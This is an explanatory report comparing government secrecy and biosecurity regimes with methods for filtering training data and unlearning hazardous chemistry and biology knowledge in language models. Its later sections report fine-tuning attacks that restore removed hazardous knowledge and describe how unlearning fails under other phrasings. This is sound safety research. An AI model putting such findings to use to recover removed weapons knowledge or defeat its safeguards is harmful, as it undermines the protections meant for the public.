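| Civilian power reactors, apart from enrichment technology | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not need |

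Basic science, including physics, chemistry and biology, is presumed unclassified. In the terms used for biology, this is mostly a line drawn by detail.

A few people make the original decisions about what is secret, and many more apply them using classification guides, which state item by item what is secret and at what level. The department reviews its guides at least every five years. The people who apply them are trained in the rules and work only in subjects they know. Developers could label data in a similar way, with a few experts settling the hard cases and other people, or software, applying their decisions.

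They could not expect to use the guides. Even an unclassified guide is shared only with people who need it, and anyone with access to Restricted Data must avoid confirming whether a suspected secret in the open literature is accurate. An accurate nuclear forget set would break both rules, because it would collect the sensitive passages and confirm that they matter.

The hardest cases involve people outside government who work out sensitive information for themselves. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and relied on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data anyway, and a federal judge blocked publication. The judge doubted the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized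 country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. When a newspaper printed similar material about six months later, the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the government can suppress what a private person pieces together from public facts.

In the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California ran in the 1960s, young physicists had already designed a bomb using open science. The laboratory judged the design credible, although the physicists did not have to obtain nuclear material or build anything. The two episodes suggest that secrecy slows trained people down more than it stops them, and that much of the protection comes from controlling nuclear material.

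### When harmless facts add up

American officials can also classify a collection of facts even when every fact in it is unclassified. An earlier presidential order, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes, allowed this if the collection revealed an association or relationship that deserved protection and that the separate items did not reveal. The current order, from 2009, keeps the rule.

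*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article for classification specialists, argues against using this power on simple collections. An adversary can gather the same unclassified items, so keeping the collection secret costs money and protects nothing. The chapter's "keystone principle" is that nobody can divide a secret into pieces that are all harmless. If a collection reveals a secret, someone misjudged at least one piece, and the remedy is to find and classify it. The chapter makes an exception when an expert compiler adds something, for example by selecting the reliable figures from a large literature.

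A footnote in the chapter describes a problem with judging items one at a time. Suppose ten papers each carry a risk of 1 and a benefit of 3, so an official releases them all. If each paper adds a separate risk but all ten provide the same benefit, the total risk is 10 and the total benefit is only 3.

It is also hard to say when a collection becomes dangerous. In a hypothetical case cited in the chapter, the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, which leaves the status of 23 locations, or 499, unclear. In a real case, a reporter requested readiness ratings for all 168 of the US Army's major combat units. An Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release the ratings, partly because people could request them one by one. In 1982 an appeals court reversed the decision and accepted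 that the combination was sensitive.

Training a language model is compilation on a huge scale, and the trained model can do some of the selecting and connecting that an expert would do. The chapter advises officials to assume that every reader is highly qualified and already knows all the related unclassified information. A large model is closer to this imaginary reader than most people are. If the keystone principle holds in biology, a developer can look for the few pieces of information that complete the hazardous knowledge and remove only those. Otherwise, filtering documents one at a time will miss dangers that arise only in combination, the recombination problem that Barez and colleagues raised.

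### Technical thresholds and published research

Export control applies mostly to goods and know-how that companies sell openly. The US Commerce Department's control list often uses technical thresholds that an engineer can check. One threshold for encryption products is a symmetric key longer than 56 bits. Thresholds make decisions consistent, but officials have to update them as technology improves. Exporters usually classify their own products first and can ask the department for a ruling, and several departments review licence applications. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has lists, but it defines a weapon by its purpose.

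The rules also cover technical information, but often only the part "required" for a controlled product. The regulations include the example of a made-up product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. With three manufacturing techniques, the product reaches only 399 megahertz, and adding two more brings it up to the threshold. Only those two count as required, so the other three are not controlled, even though nobody could make the product without them. This rule applies the bottleneck position, which works when someone can say exactly what each piece of knowledge contributes. That is much easier for a manufacturing process than for virology.

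Two exclusions protect general science from export controls. The controls generally do not cover unclassified technology that its owner has published without restricting who may pass it on. They also generally do not cover fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as the scientists have not accepted secrecy conditions. The second exclusion reflects National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify the work if national security requires control.

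These exclusions depend on how information circulates, regardless of what someone could do with it. Because most pretraining text is already public, a filter that followed the exclusions literally would remove almost nothing. Export officials assume that restricting what anyone can already look up achieves little. A developer who removes public virology from a model, by contrast, assumes that the model would make this knowledge easier to find and use. The trial by Hong and colleagues only weakly supports that assumption.

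### Experiments of concern

American rules on risky biology go back to a 2004 report by a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out. It defined them by their effects and did not list organisms. The experiments were those that would make a vaccine ineffective, create resistance to treatments, make a pathogen more harmful, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or enable its use as a weapon.

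In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions of two bird flu papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. But no system existed for passing the withheld details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March, after seeing revised manuscripts, the advisers voted to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year.

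The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to the journal. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the work counted as basic research. The dispute shows that experts can agree on the general topic but disagree about which details to withhold.

US policy has since moved back and forth between lists and functions:

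| Year | What brought research under review |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven outcomes, in work with any of 15 named agents and toxins |
| 2024 | More outcomes and a much longer list of agents, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential |
| 2026 | Seven outcomes, in work with any biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow |

Between the 2012 and 2024 policies, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities) in 2014 and introduced expert review for it in 2017. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the review panel considered only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The 2024 policy "vastly expands" the biological agents and kinds of experiment that need review, according to COGR, an association of research universities.

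That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the activities the order covers resemble the experimental outcomes in earlier policies.

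The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It prohibits federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Five of the outcomes closely follow the Fink list. The other two are making a host population more susceptible and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. Work that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can go ahead after outside review. "Might" here means that experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, rather than consider it possible but highly unlikely.

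The researcher first decides whether the policy covers the work and has to confirm that decision in writing. The researcher's institution and the funding agency then check it. A single independent body reviews the difficult cases and can audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work falls outside the policy. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years for a violation.

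General science is supposed to stay open. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as no obstacle to doing or publishing basic research. But the American Society for Microbiology believes the policy's broad categories will impede work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules worry that the vague wording will add confusion.

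The influenza vaccine team could run into this vagueness. An experiment to learn which changes would let the virus escape next year's vaccine might produce one of the seven outcomes, since the list includes making an immunization less effective. Whether the policy covers the experiment then depends on how much harm could follow. Reviewers should weigh that harm against the experiment's medical value, and two careful reviewers could reach different answers.

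The policy also controls experiments more than knowledge. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves countries, institutions or people of concern. The restrictions start when someone proposes to make the agent. Government reviewers can wait for that step because they see the proposal, but a model's developer usually won't learn what a user does after a conversation.

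The policy was still not fully in operation in late 2026. Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance for institutions. In July, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay on hold until it set its own requirements. Those requirements were still pending according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November.

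### A nuclear classifier built without sharing secrets

In all three regimes, people judge documents, products or proposals. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, tried to automate a similar judgement for chatbot conversations. They wanted a classifier that could distinguish questions about building a weapon from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

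The agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other everything. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs that was safe to share with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier. To check the classifier, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, both concerning and benign, and the agency confirmed whether the results matched the correct labels. They repeated this cycle to improve the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

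In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Because all the errors were misses, the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the miss rate of 5.2% multiplied by the share of prompts that were concerning, which works out to about 73%. With 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been benign. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 benign prompts could still wrongly flag up to about 4% of benign prompts in general.

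Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter in real use, because very few people ask a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would catch about 95 of the concerning conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its alarms would then be false. The test may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts for training as well as testing.

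Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real Claude traffic. It caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. It also flagged harmless conversations about Middle East news, because recent events there had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well but gave no error rates for real traffic.

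The project shows that a developer can use an agency's secret expertise without receiving the secrets, much as WMDP uses publishable questions to stand in for dangerous ones. But the classifier's mistakes involving news stories show how much the right label can depend on context outside a single exchange.

### What can carry over to training text

The most useful criterion for training text is the distinction in nuclear rules between a general description and a critical detail. An expert in the subject can apply it to a passage without knowing who will read it. Technical thresholds, such as lists of organisms, are easier to automate but less accurate, and they work best for choosing which documents to review more closely. Criteria based on function fall between the two. A reader can usually tell that a paper describes a change that makes a virus spread more easily, but the 2026 policy also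 requires a judgement about consequences, and the paper may not contain enough information to support one.

Some criteria require knowledge of the wider field. To decide whether information is mainly useful for weapons, or whether a technique is what takes a product past a threshold, an expert has to know what else people use it for and what they could do without it. Experts could write these judgements into a guide for whole classes of text. Compilation is even harder to judge, because the danger comes from combining documents. A developer would have to test what a trained model can put together, then trace that back to the documents that made it possible.

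Criteria based on a user's purpose and identity belong at the point of use, in classifiers and access rules, because the text does not contain that information. The benefits of sharing knowledge also change with events. In an outbreak, an agency can release a document the same day, but a developer who has removed the knowledge from a model must retrain the model on it or provide another model that still has it.

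Developers may also want to copy the nuclear rule that information stays public when the case for secrecy is seriously uncertain. A developer who tunes a filter to miss as little hazardous text as possible makes the opposite choice, and the text wrongly removed is mostly ordinary science close to the boundary.

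## Chemistry, where poisons, medicines and pesticides share a science

Hazardous chemistry is hard to separate from benign chemistry because some of the worst products came out of ordinary research. In 1936 a German chemist looking for better insecticides discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, and in the 1950s British pesticide research led to an even more toxic family of agents. Nerve agents block an enzyme that clears away a chemical messenger between nerves and muscles. Many insecticides block the same enzyme, as do some Alzheimer's medicines, at doses that help the patient.

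A harmless project, such as developing an insecticide that kills mosquitoes but spares bees and people, requires knowing how this enzyme differs between species and which compounds are toxic at what dose. It also requires making compounds, purifying them and checking the result, as most working chemists do. Chemistry has no specialist field that an AI developer could mark off as easily as reverse genetics in biology, because the skills for making a poison are mostly the skills for making a drug.

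The chemistry part of WMDP shows the same overlap. Of its 408 questions, 245 (60%) concern the properties, synthesis, purification or analysis of hazardous materials, and so draw on skills that any chemistry degree teaches. Another 121 (30%) concern obtaining materials, deploying a weapon or avoiding detection, which ordinary chemists rarely need to know about. The remaining 42 fall into a miscellaneous category that includes how people would respond to an attack, which emergency planners also need to know.

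### Measured but not removed

Li and colleagues tested models on chemistry but chose not to make them unlearn it. They considered the questions useful for measuring hazard, but were unsure whether the benefit of removing the knowledge would outweigh the harm to a model's general abilities. They made this decision by judgement, without running an experiment to settle the question.

Their account of the threat suggests one reason to doubt the benefit, although they do not make this connection. Someone making a chemical weapon would have to avoid the authorities, and so would usually work outside a regulated laboratory, where materials and suitable equipment are much harder to get. If getting these is the main obstacle, removing chemistry knowledge from a model does less to reduce the risk.

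Using RMU to unlearn biology and cybersecurity left the models' knowledge of chemistry largely intact. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions both before and after unlearning. Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, fell from 55.2% to 54.7%, and Yi-34B from 58.6% to 55.4%. Hazardous chemistry is therefore separate enough from hazardous biology that developers have to target it directly to remove it.

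Zephyr-7B also started with a lower score in chemistry than in biology. Corrected for guessing, its 45.8% in chemistry becomes about 28%, compared with 52% in biology. Because the starting score is closer to the guessing level and the test has only 408 questions, it is harder to tell a good removal method from a mediocre one.

### What later papers found

Many later papers on unlearning skip chemistry. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) all use WMDP but measure forgetting only in biology and cybersecurity. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues built forget sets for those two fields but not for chemistry. Developers still test models with WMDP's chemistry questions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies all 408 to a new model.

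A few researchers have tried to remove hazardous chemistry knowledge from models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) used a private collection of hazardous chemistry text as the forget set. It compared RMU and other methods with a new one called TAR, which repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model to resist it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared seven methods. Two of them, NPO and its variant SimNPO, train a model to treat text from the forget set as answers to avoid. The paper's own method, MANSU, finds the layers that contribute most to hazardous answers and changes only those. It makes each change large enough to survive quantization, the rounding of weights to reduce the computing resources a model needs.

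| Method | Model | Chemistry questions, before and after (%) | General knowledge, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Llama-3-8B | 47.8 → 27.5 | 68.2 → 67.6 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B | 47.8 → 28.4 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| NPO | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 → 25.3 | 60.3 → 53.8 |
| SimNPO | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 → 23.3 | 60.3 → 19.5 |
| MANSU | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 → 33.3 | 60.3 → 58.4 |
| MANSU | Qwen-3-8B | 56.0 → 30.7 | 74.1 → 71.4 |

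These results partly answer the doubt that Li and colleagues raised. RMU brought the chemistry score close to guessing and lowered the general knowledge score by only 0.6 points, so the general loss can be small. It can also be severe, as with SimNPO, which left a general knowledge score of 19.5%, below the level expected from blind guessing.

The main results do not show what happened to ordinary chemistry knowledge. The general score for RMU and TAR leaves out the MMLU subjects related to the field being removed. Sadhu and colleagues report only the overall MMLU score, which would barely change if scores in its two chemistry subjects collapsed. There is some sign of wider damage in their results on the WMDP chemistry questions they set aside for the model to keep, where MANSU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 53.3% to 39.8%.

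The choice of retain set makes damage to ordinary chemistry more likely. TAR's retain set combined general instructions with biology text, and RMU's was a collection of Wikipedia articles. Neither included text chosen to protect ordinary chemistry, so the insecticide team cannot be sure that a model would keep the chemistry knowledge the team uses.

Most of the removals also failed to withstand further fine-tuning. The RMU model's chemistry score returned to 46.0% on average, almost where it had started. TAR's stayed at 27.1% across 24 kinds of fine-tuning attack, but the model had lost nearly 12 points in general knowledge. The chemistry test was easier than the biology test, which included attacks with hazardous text from a source not used to train the defence. The researchers left those attacks out for chemistry because they could not find a second collection of similar quality.

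*Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) tested its system, SciGuard, as a safeguard around GPT-4. SciGuard significantly lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the chemistry questions, while accuracy on 200 MMLU questions stayed about the same. It withheld answers but did not remove the knowledge from GPT-4.

### Lists and intentions

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was designed to ban chemical weapons without banning the chemical industry. The first of its two devices is a set of three *schedules*, which list chemicals and families of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers others that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers risky chemicals that industry does make in large quantities.

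The second device is the *general purpose criterion*, which defines a chemical weapon. Any toxic chemical, or any chemical used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

The criterion is necessary because the schedules are incomplete. Chlorine is not on any of them because cities disinfect drinking water with it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. The type of nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not added to the schedules until 2020, but the treaty already prohibited its use as a weapon.

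A data filter can use the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules to decide what to remove, by searching training text for the names and registry numbers of listed chemicals or checking whether a written formula belongs to a listed family. Such a filter would be crude. It would remove clinical papers along with hazardous ones, because Schedule 1 includes mechlorethamine, which doctors have used against cancer since the 1940s. It would also miss chlorine, which is not on the schedules, and adding chlorine would remove much of the writing about clean water.

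Lists also go out of date, as export-control lists do. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChemGuard-MS*, tested whether software could have flagged compounds that American regulators had newly restricted, mostly drugs, by their similarity to compounds already under control. When set to flag about 5% of ordinary comparison compounds, the software caught 57 of 58 new compounds whose core structure was already familiar, but only 33 of 49 whose core structure was new. Checking for similarity can therefore help extend a list, but it works least well on the compounds that differ most from those already listed. The exact rates may not apply to warfare agents, which are a different group of chemicals.

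No filter can apply the general purpose criterion, because a paper on the enzyme that insecticides block contains the same words whether the reader wants to protect crops or hurt people. Inspectors can also compare the amount of a chemical in a warehouse with what its owner plausibly needs, but knowledge can't be measured that way. The closest substitute is to judge what a passage is about, as Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text does. This works best for text on deploying a weapon, which has few peaceful readers, and worst for text on synthesis.

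Software that runs when someone uses a model can also take the user's request into account. Shao and colleagues' system checks the compound and classifies the request as seeking a description, protective advice, help making or altering the compound, or help acquiring it. It blocked 93.9% of requests to make or acquire risky compounds and held the rest for human review, but allowed 98.3% of requests for descriptions and protective advice. It also blocked or held 25.1% of requests to make or acquire the ordinary comparison compounds, mostly because it could not confirm a compound's identity or source. The test requests came from templates whose wording the researchers had examined during development, so real requests would probably cause more errors.

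Even this system evaluates actions, which are only a rough guide to intent because a licensed drug manufacturer and a criminal may send the same request.

### Toxicology and the direction of a search

Knowledge of what makes a chemical poisonous is difficult to remove from AI models because it also helps researchers find safe medicines. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) worked with software that a drug company used to propose new medicines. It included a model that predicts toxicity so that the search could avoid harmful molecules. As an exercise for a security conference, they made the software favour toxicity instead. It then proposed known warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic.

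The researchers made none of these molecules, so the experiment does not show that the predictions were right or that anyone could have produced the compounds. It does show that a toxicity model built to help avoid poisons can also be used to find them, because both tasks require predicting which molecules are toxic.

Toxicology therefore can't be divided into a protective part to keep and a harmful part to delete. A model without it could not warn the insecticide team that a promising compound is likely to harm farm workers, or tell a doctor which drugs are dangerous together. The model might also become worse at judging requests. Barez and colleagues warn that removing dual-use knowledge can leave blind spots in a model's own safeguards, and a model that no longer recognises a compound as toxic has less reason to refuse to help make it.

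Removing toxicology from a chatbot would also have limited benefit. It would not affect specialised tools such as the software Urbina and colleagues used, which was trained on molecular data. Many poisons are already well known, so someone planning harm may not need a model to suggest one. Knowledge of how to produce and deploy poisons looks like a better target, though production relies on skills that all chemists share.

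### When one synthesis is gone

A developer could delete only the instructions for making one dangerous compound instead of removing whole subjects. Barez and colleagues warn that the model might then give an alternative route that uses other starting materials. They also suggest that models may develop new routes that are harder to detect. They support neither claim with an experiment or a citation, so both are hypotheses.

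The first is plausible. Chemists can often make a compound in several ways, and planning a route from available materials is a standard part of their training. A model that keeps general chemistry keeps some of this ability, so a deleted route may be derivable. But the best-known route to a compound is often well known because it works, and an improvised replacement may fail or demand more skill. Deleting a route could therefore make misuse harder without making it impossible.

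The paper does not give the mechanism that the stronger claim requires. The unlearning objective does not reward discovering new chemistry, so a model that loses one route should have the same alternatives as before, or fewer. However, the route it offers first could change. Authorities watch the materials that known routes require, so a less familiar route might attract less attention. Removal could therefore make misuse harder to detect, but only if the replacement route works.

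Researchers could test this safely with a common medicine. They would remove every description of its usual synthesis from one model, then ask that model for a way to make the medicine and an unmodified model for its second-best route. Chemists would judge the proposals without knowing which model had produced them. If the two sets were equally good, the removal would have taken away one route but left the model's ability to find others intact. WMDP cannot test this, because choosing among four answers does not require a model to plan a synthesis.

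If the alternatives turn out to be good, the developer would have to weaken the model's general ability to plan syntheses, and the insecticide team would lose one of its main reasons for using the model.

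## Choosing what to forget and what to keep

Once a developer has decided which parts of chemistry or biology are hazardous, they have to convey that decision to the unlearning algorithm through examples rather than a written policy. The algorithm works from a forget set and a retain set, so the boundary it applies is whatever distinguishes the two.

Li and colleagues built a forget set and a retain set for biology, and another pair for cybersecurity. Both biology sets consist of PubMed papers. The forget set contains papers they used to write the WMDP questions. For the retain set, they sampled general biology papers, leaving out those in the forget set and using keywords to exclude the hazardous topics. For the cybersecurity forget set, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for passages on offensive techniques. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 10 for practical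 detail, and they kept only those that scored 9 or more. For the retain set, they searched for ordinary computing topics, such as databases and operating systems.

The biology forget set separates hazardous from benign knowledge by topic, while the cybersecurity forget set does so by level of detail. Neither retain set covers the benign material closest to what is being forgotten. The biology retain set excludes papers by keyword, which probably removes much harmless virology, including vaccine research, and none of the search terms for the computing retain set concern defending a network.

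### How RMU uses the two sets

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes how a model processes hazardous text. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. Later layers work from the activations of earlier ones, so if an early layer produces unusable activations for hazardous text, the later layers have little to build an answer from.

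Before training starts, RMU picks a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout. The forget loss measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from a point at distance c along that direction:

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget text

Here h(t) is a token's activation in the model that RMU is changing, and ‖…‖² is a squared distance. The retain loss compares activations on benign text with h₀(t), the activation of the same token in an untouched copy of the model:

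L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain text

RMU then minimises L_forget + α · L_retain. The direction u is random. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, but Li and colleagues found that it worked because it made the activations larger, and that a random direction worked just as well.

For Zephyr-7B they used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1200. One update then goes as follows:

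1. The model reads a batch of hazardous text, and RMU measures how far each token's activation at layer 7 is from c·u.
2. The model and its untouched copy both read a batch of benign text, and RMU measures how far apart their activations are at layer 7.
3. RMU multiplies the retain loss by 1200, adds the forget loss, and calculates how the weights in layers 5, 6 and 7 affect the total.
4. It adjusts those weights slightly to lower the total. The next update does the same for the other field, so that biology and cybersecurity alternate.

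A made-up example with two numbers per activation, instead of thousands, shows how the two losses balance. If u is (0.6, 0.8), the target c·u is (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token that starts at (1, 0) has a squared distance from the target of 2.9² + 5.2², or about 35.5. The retain loss starts at zero because the two copies of the model are still identical, so the first update follows the forget loss alone. If this update moves the token a tenth of the way to the target, the forget loss falls by 6.7. The same change to the weights also shifts activations on benign text. If these move by 0.1, the retain term rises by 1200 × 0.1², or 12. This is more than the drop in the forget loss, so later updates will pull the benign activations back.

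*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also combines a forget loss with a retain loss. Zephyr-7B scored 56.6% on MMLU with the retain loss and 26.8%, barely above guessing, without it.

### Why the general-biology papers went unused

Li and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for unlearning instead of their biology and computing retain sets, because RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. They explain that retain text that was too similar could teach the model the removed knowledge again.

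The formula shows why this happens. Suppose the same passage appears in both sets. The forget loss pulls its activations towards c·u while the retain loss holds them at h₀, and the total is smallest at

h = (c·u + α·h₀) / (1 + α)

With α = 1200, the activations move less than a thousandth of the way to the target, so the model keeps the knowledge in the passage. General-biology papers only resemble the forget papers, so the conflict is weaker. But where the network processes both kinds of text the same way, protecting knowledge of the general papers also protects knowledge of the forget papers.

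*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes a similar conflict in image classifiers. In one test, a network had to forget bees but still recognise other insects. When the first stage of training protected closely related images as well as distant ones, the network forgot less completely and still recognised 5% of the test images it should have forgotten. This failure is small, so protecting closely related data does not always ruin unlearning.

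Using WikiText avoided the conflict, but training then included almost no examples of benign knowledge near the boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU therefore cannot determine exactly what to remove and what to keep. This gap would explain the steep losses they found in introductory virology and computer security.

Ling and colleagues give a simple example of the damage. They used the WMDP forget sets with WikiText, then asked the models which pigment makes plants green. The model treated with RMU answered correctly, but it produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface with terms such as "biosecurity".

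The model trained with their own method answered correctly both times, although the method used the same retain text. It moves hazardous activations towards nearby activations from the retain text, whereas RMU pushes them towards a random point. Some of the damage therefore comes from RMU's choice of target, and better data alone might not prevent it. Coverage of the retain text still mattered. On MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question, the model scored 43.0% with 5,000 reference points from the retain text and 37.7% with 512, although its ordinary MMLU score was the same.

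### Better-matched examples

PubMed papers and Wikipedia articles also differ in ways unrelated to hazard, such as style and layout. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) had trouble using the original sets, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU, and suspected that these differences were the cause. A model could satisfy the training objective by breaking down on any text that reads like a journal article, and might still answer WMDP questions, which are written very differently.

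To make the sets more alike, Lee and colleagues had a language model write questions and answers from the four collections that Li and colleagues had built. The questions from the hazardous text became the forget set. The retain set was half questions from the benign text and half WikiText, a mixture they chose after trying several. Their explanation for the original difficulty remains a hypothesis. The benign biology questions came from papers selected to avoid the hazardous topics, so the new sets matched in format but still lacked benign questions close to those topics.

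In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) filled this gap for a few topics unrelated to weapons, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. For that topic, their retain questions start with other facts about the shuttle, then move to the Columbia disaster and more distant subjects. Some imitate the wording of the forget questions, and others use the word "Challenger" in a different sense, as in the ocean trench Challenger Deep. Without such examples, most methods damaged the models' ability to handle the word itself. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", the models gave wrong answers or gibberish.

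The researchers compared these fuller sets with simpler ones, in which the forget set had only direct questions about the disaster and the retain set had only questions on related topics. The fuller forget set also included reversed questions, which give the fact and ask for the event. The table shows results for a small Llama model. GradDiff worsens the model's predictions on the forget set while training it normally on the retain set, and JensUn trains it to decline to answer questions in the forget set.

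| Method | Facts revealed under at least one phrasing, simpler → fuller sets (%) | Score on retain questions, simpler → fuller sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| NPO | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| RMU | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |

With the fuller sets, GradDiff and JensUn removed nearly all the facts even though the retain questions came very close to them, so the problem that led to the use of WikiText is not inevitable. RMU, however, left every fact retrievable under some phrasing. The disaster was also an easier target than hazardous virology, because Peleg and colleagues could reduce it to 25 facts and write questions around each one.

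*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* takes its benign examples from *ConceptGuard*, which pairs harmful and benign uses of the same concept. The benign halves of 2,076 pairs serve as calibration questions. The method records the model's activations on these questions, then blocks weight changes that would affect the main patterns in those activations. The model never trains on the benign examples, so it cannot relearn hazardous knowledge directly from them. The forget set consists of 800 passages from the WMDP cybersecurity collection.

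On 519 pairs kept for testing, the share of hazardous questions that Qwen3.5-4B answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it still answered all the benign ones. However, any response that is not a refusal counts as an answer, so benign answers could have become wrong without changing this result. The model also kept nearly all its hazardous knowledge, as its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Granite-4.2-3B did lose knowledge, with its WMDP score falling from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score dropped from 52.4% to 32.3%. Protecting the benign patterns more strictly raised its MMLU score to 43.3%, but also raised its WMDP score to 33.3%. The paper does not compare the method with RMU, so it cannot show whether matched calibration questions are better than WikiText.

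Finding neighbours for a whole field is harder than for one event. *GRACE* (2026), which selects examples by the weight changes they would cause, notes that earlier selection methods assume the developer already has both sets or can easily identify neighbours from the data's structure. Records about named people often have this structure, but scientific texts are not labelled to show which harmless passages lie closest to a hazardous one.

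### Facts that share a passage

Even well-matched sets may fail if the model learned the hazardous and benign facts from the same passages. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested this in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* with fictional people, which let them control everything the models read about each person. They taught small models the same facts in different arrangements and then tried to remove some of the facts. One arrangement gave each fact its own text, and another combined several facts in a paragraph, like a short biography.

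They scored the results on a scale where 0.5 means the model lost the facts it should keep as fast as the ones it should forget. Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when each fact had its own text. When facts shared a paragraph, scores were almost always close to 0.5, so unlearning could hardly separate them. Unlearning worked better when the researchers removed everything in a paragraph, or when each fact in the paragraph had its own sentence.

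Wu and colleagues suspect that shared wording ties the facts together as the model learns them. They cite earlier research in which models trained on several versions of a biography came to link all of a person's facts to their name. Facts were harder to remove when the model had learned them from three paraphrases instead of one text, but removal did less damage when the model had seen paraphrases of the facts it was supposed to keep.

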